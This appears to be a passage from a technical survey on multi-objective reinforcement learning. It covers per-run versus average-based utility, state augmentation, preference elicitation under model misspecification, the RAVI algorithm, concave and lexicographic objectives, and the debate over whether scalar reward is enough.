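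The two criteria lead to different choices for the robot. If we judge policies by their average returns, the best policy is to take B with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2. Its average return is (6.4, 6), which just meets the battery requirement and is worth 6.4. But on any single trip, the robot either takes B and returns with 5 units or takes D and delivers nothing. If we judge each trip separately, the mixture is therefore worth 0, and the best policy is C, which is worth 3.

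An emergency reserve must be available on every trip, so this user should judge each run separately. If the requirement instead limited the robot's average power draw from a shared charger, averages would be the right criterion. A method designed for one criterion gives no guarantee for the other.

### Recording past rewards in the state

The criteria also differ in whether the agent needs memory. In an example adapted from Roijers and colleagues, an agent reaches a state having collected either (3, 3) or (5, 0), with equal probability. It then makes a last choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5). The utility is the smaller of the two totals.

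| Last choice | Utility after (3, 3) | Utility after (5, 0) | Average utility | Utility of the average totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0, 5) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 6 |
| (4, 4) after (3, 3), (0, 5) after (5, 0) | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

When each run is judged separately, the policy that chooses actions based on past rewards is best. No scalar reward on the original states can reproduce this preference. The policy sometimes takes one action and sometimes the other in the same state, so a reward that made it optimal would have to make both actions optimal there. The other three policies would then be optimal too.

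Judged by averages, the coin toss does as well as the policy with memory, because for any policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same occupancy frequencies.

If a user judges each run separately, a planner can restore additivity by adding the totals so far to the state. The reward for each step is then the resulting increase in utility. Over a run of fixed length, these increases add up to the utility of the final totals, apart from a constant. If the utility is unknown but is a weighted sum of known functions of the totals, the reward is linear in the unknown weights and the problem is an IRMDP again. For the robot, the functions might be the parcels, the battery, and the parcels counted only if at least 6 units of battery remain. Route C then has the value vector (3, 7, 3), and the third component is 0 for every other route. The user's weights are (0, 0, 1).

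The drawback is that the planner may need a separate copy of each original state for every possible combination of reward totals. If a run has 100 steps and each objective earns 0 or 1 per step, there are about 10,000 combinations for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

Enlarging the state does not help a user who judges by averages. The mixture of B and D is worth 6.4 to this user, although each is worth 0 alone. With a scalar reward, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. The problem is therefore no longer an IRMDP. A convex coverage set is still useful, because the planner can build the best mixture from it.

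### Answers that fit no weights

If a planner wrongly assumes a weighted sum, the user's answers may reveal the error. Suppose the user judges run by run and prefers C to both B and D. Preferring C to B implies w ≤ 2/7, and preferring C to D implies w ≥ 1/2, so the weight set is empty.

The planner might assume a user error and look for the weight that violates the answers least. That weight is w = 5/13, at which the planner would recommend B or D, both worth nothing to the user.

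A planner that asks only about policies in a convex coverage set will not detect the contradiction, because it never asks about C. The user is indifferent between A, B and D. If the user picks arbitrarily, the planner needs at most two questions to settle on a route, and some weight always fits the answers. If the user reports a tie between A and B, the planner concludes that w is exactly 5/9 and stops. Only another question could expose the error, because a tie between B and D would require w = 5/13, but the planner no longer needs to ask one. Even then, the error would stay hidden if the planner treats a tie as "too close to call" and allows for differences of 0.91 or more.

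A user who judges by averages can cause the planner to fail in another way. This user prefers the mixture (6.4, 6) to B, which implies w ≤ 5/13, and to D, which implies w ≥ 5/13. These preferences appear to identify the weight exactly, as w = 5/13, but most solvers return either B or D at that weight, and the user gets 0 instead of 6.4.

So a planner should include some unsupported policies in its questions, even though no weighted sum would lead it to recommend them. After settling on B, it could ask for a choice between B and C.

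Repeating a question helps to distinguish a wrong model from careless answers, because random mistakes don't usually repeat. Under the Bradley-Terry model with c = 1, no weight gives this user's two answers about C a joint probability above about 11%. If the user gives the same two answers three times, this upper limit falls to about 0.1%, assuming that mistakes are independent.

Another test is to predict answers to questions that the planner did not use for fitting, as in the heart transplant study. But all the profiles in that study had length one, so each had the highest weighted sum for some weights. Participants never had to judge an option like C, which a mixture of two others beats on every objective, so a preference for such compromises could show up only through less direct inconsistencies.

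### Richer models and how much they must learn

Adding functions of the totals, such as the parcels delivered with at least 6 units left, keeps the model linear in its unknown weights, so all the earlier methods for choosing questions still work. But the designer has to guess which functions matter. If the required reserve is unknown, the model needs a separate function for each reserve level that would change the ranking of the routes, and each function adds an unknown weight.

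A more flexible option is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Hayes and colleagues describe work by Zintgraf and colleagues that fits one to a user's comparisons and assumes that more of an objective is never worse. This avoids choosing the functions in advance. However, the usual Gaussian processes favour smooth functions, so they would need many comparisons to locate a sudden jump at 6 units.

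When there are many objectives, we have to assume something about the utility. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* considers two users whose utilities are always 0 or 1 and never fall when an objective improves. It proves that finding an outcome with the highest total utility, with probability at least 2/3, can require a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A comparison with three possible answers provides fewer than two bits, so the number of comparisons can grow exponentially too.

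The proof uses profiles that have the same positive score on half the objectives and zero on the rest. None of these profiles is at least as good as another on every objective, so a user can accept or reject each one independently of the others. There are 20 such profiles for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty. This growth is a good reason to assume that preferences have some structure, but that structure need not be a weighted sum. It is also a weaker reason when there are only six objectives, as in the heart study.

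### Planning for single runs

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an algorithm for users who judge each run separately and whose utility function is known. In its introductory example, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left. It can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. A user who wants both neighbourhoods served prefers one ride in each, but no weighted sum selects that option. The taxi must serve A before leaving it, so its action in A has to depend on what it has already done.

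Their planner works backwards from the end of the run. Let R be the totals so far and t the number of steps left. Without discounting, the best achievable average utility is

V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

R can take too many values, so the algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), rounds each total down to a multiple of α. For runs of T steps and d objectives, its running time is of order |S|²|A|(T/α)^d. This is much faster than considering every history, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

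Peng and colleagues prove that a small enough α makes the loss as small as desired, provided that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in utility. The robot user's preference does not meet this condition. Rounding 6.1 units down to 5.9 would turn a good trip into a worthless one, and an even smaller rounding error could do the same.

They tested RAVI on a taxi task with a separate objective for each queue of passengers, and on a task where an agent gathers resources and avoids damage. In the second task, utility is the number of resources gathered minus a penalty that rises steeply once damage exceeds 2. This penalty is a softer version of the robot's battery requirement.

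| Task and utility | RAVI | Best other method | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 2 queues, geometric mean | 7.56 | 6.41 | 0 |
| Taxi, 5 queues, geometric mean | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Taxi, 2 queues, minimum | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0 |
| Resources with a damage limit | 3.40 | 1.44 | 1.20 |

The weighted sum scored 0 on the taxi tasks in the table because it left at least one queue without rides, which makes both the geometric mean and the minimum 0. RAVI was usually the best method, but a simpler one beat it when the utility was the minimum of two queues. An exact planner could not lose, so the rounding or something else in the setup must have lowered RAVI's score. Both tasks were deterministic, so the experiments do not show how well RAVI handles chance events.

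### Learning for average outcomes

Most theoretical work on users who judge by averages assumes a concave utility, under which further gains in an objective matter less and less. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that weighted sums are a special case of concave utility.

A learner without access to the model cannot maximize the utility directly over the occupancy frequencies. To improve its policy, it must work out how much a small increase in each objective would raise the utility, which depends on average totals that it can only estimate. With a logarithmic utility, for example, one more unit of an objective is worth about 1/V when its average total is V. If V is 10 but the learner's estimate is equally likely to be 5 or 15, its estimate of 1/V averages 0.133 instead of 0.1, so on average it gives this objective too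 much weight even though its estimate of V is unbiased.

Reducing this bias takes larger samples. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that existing methods of this kind need about 1/ε⁴ samples to come within ε of the best policy because of the bias. Their own method needs about 1/ε², the same rate as for a single reward, so making ε ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times.

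The learner picks its sample size at random, drawing two runs with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on up to a limit. It subtracts the estimate from the first half of the sample from the estimate from the whole sample, then divides the difference by the probability of drawing that sample size. It adds this correction to an estimate from one run. On average, the result matches the estimate from the largest allowed sample, but the average number of runs grows only with the logarithm of that size. If the utility is smooth enough, the bias shrinks faster and the learner does not need the corrections.

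### Constraints and strict priorities

The robot user who judges by averages wants as many parcels as possible with an average of at least 6 units of battery. This is a constrained MDP, which a linear program over the occupancy frequencies can solve. Roijers and colleagues cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that problems with M constraints need at most M random actions, after which the policy can be deterministic and stationary. For the robot, one random choice between B and D is enough.

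Under a strict priority, or lexicographic preference, the user compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. A user who puts battery before parcels always chooses D. A weighted sum makes the same choice when w is below 5/13. In any finite MDP, a small enough positive weight on the less important objective picks the same best policy as the strict priority, but no single positive weight does so in every MDP. For example, with w = 0.1, the robot would switch to a new route with 100 parcels and 9 units of battery, but this user would not. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for MDPs with lexicographic preferences.

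### Whether a scalar reward is enough

Researchers disagree about how much these cases matter for the reward hypothesis. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximizing a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argue that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and regard multi-objective learning as a specialized case.

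Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar rewards are the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one component. They point out that weighted sums can miss trade-offs and that no scalar represents a lexicographic preference. They also argue that animals have several drives that no single signal could combine, since pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also criticizes the reward hypothesis but rejects this last kind of argument, because the state can include whatever determines how important each drive currently is. It objects instead that a goal with a constraint may require a random policy, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal for a scalar reward.

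Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a scalar reward can express. They start from the four standard axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: the user can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
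- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms are enough for a scalar reward that may depend on the whole history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. When the same event precedes two options, it may only multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward of this kind represents it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

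The user who cares about the smaller of two totals violates only the fifth axiom. With no earlier rewards, this user prefers (4, 4) to (0, 5), because the smaller total is 4 rather than 0. After earlier rewards of (5, 0), the same choices give totals of (9, 4) and (5, 5), so the user prefers (0, 5). Recording the totals in the state solves the problem.

The robot user who judges by averages violates independence. This user prefers C, which is worth 3, to B, which is worth 0, but mixing each equally with D reverses the preference. The mixture of C and D averages (1.5, 8.5) and is worth 1.5, while the mixture of B and D averages (4, 7.5) and is worth 4. This user also violates continuity. C ranks between B and the best mixture, which is worth 6.4, so continuity requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as C. But any such gamble brings the average battery below 6 and is therefore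 worth 0.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their definition of a goal. Critics use the same kind of example as evidence against the hypothesis. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the axioms. Independence is plausible when only one outcome will happen, because an option that did not occur should not affect the value of one that did. It is less plausible for a limit on average power use, where every trip counts towards the same average. However, 100 trips can also be treated as a single long run, with the battery used so far included in the state. The robot can then take B 80 times and D 20 times, and a scalar reward on the enlarged state can represent this goal.

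Attitudes to risk are a less clear case than Silver and colleagues suggest. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the user scores each policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance of the total, the best policy is to add the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. If the state includes the first number, a scalar reward can make this policy optimal. But no scalar reward can reproduce the user's whole ranking of policies, because a penalty on variance violates the independence axiom.

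Completeness can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward rules out goals that a person cannot compare, and suggests being open to other ways of describing goals. Having goals that cannot be compared is different from having unknown weights. A user whose weights the planner does not know can still rank every pair of policies, whereas a committee that cannot agree on the value of a view may have no complete ranking.

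*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that no reward on the given states can express certain tasks. One such task is to take different actions in two states when it does not matter which action goes with which state. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that, for a particular environment, either find a reward that expresses the task or establish that none exists.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent that sees each objective separately can prepare for a change in the user's weights. This advantage remains even if the reward hypothesis is true and the user's utility is a weighted sum.
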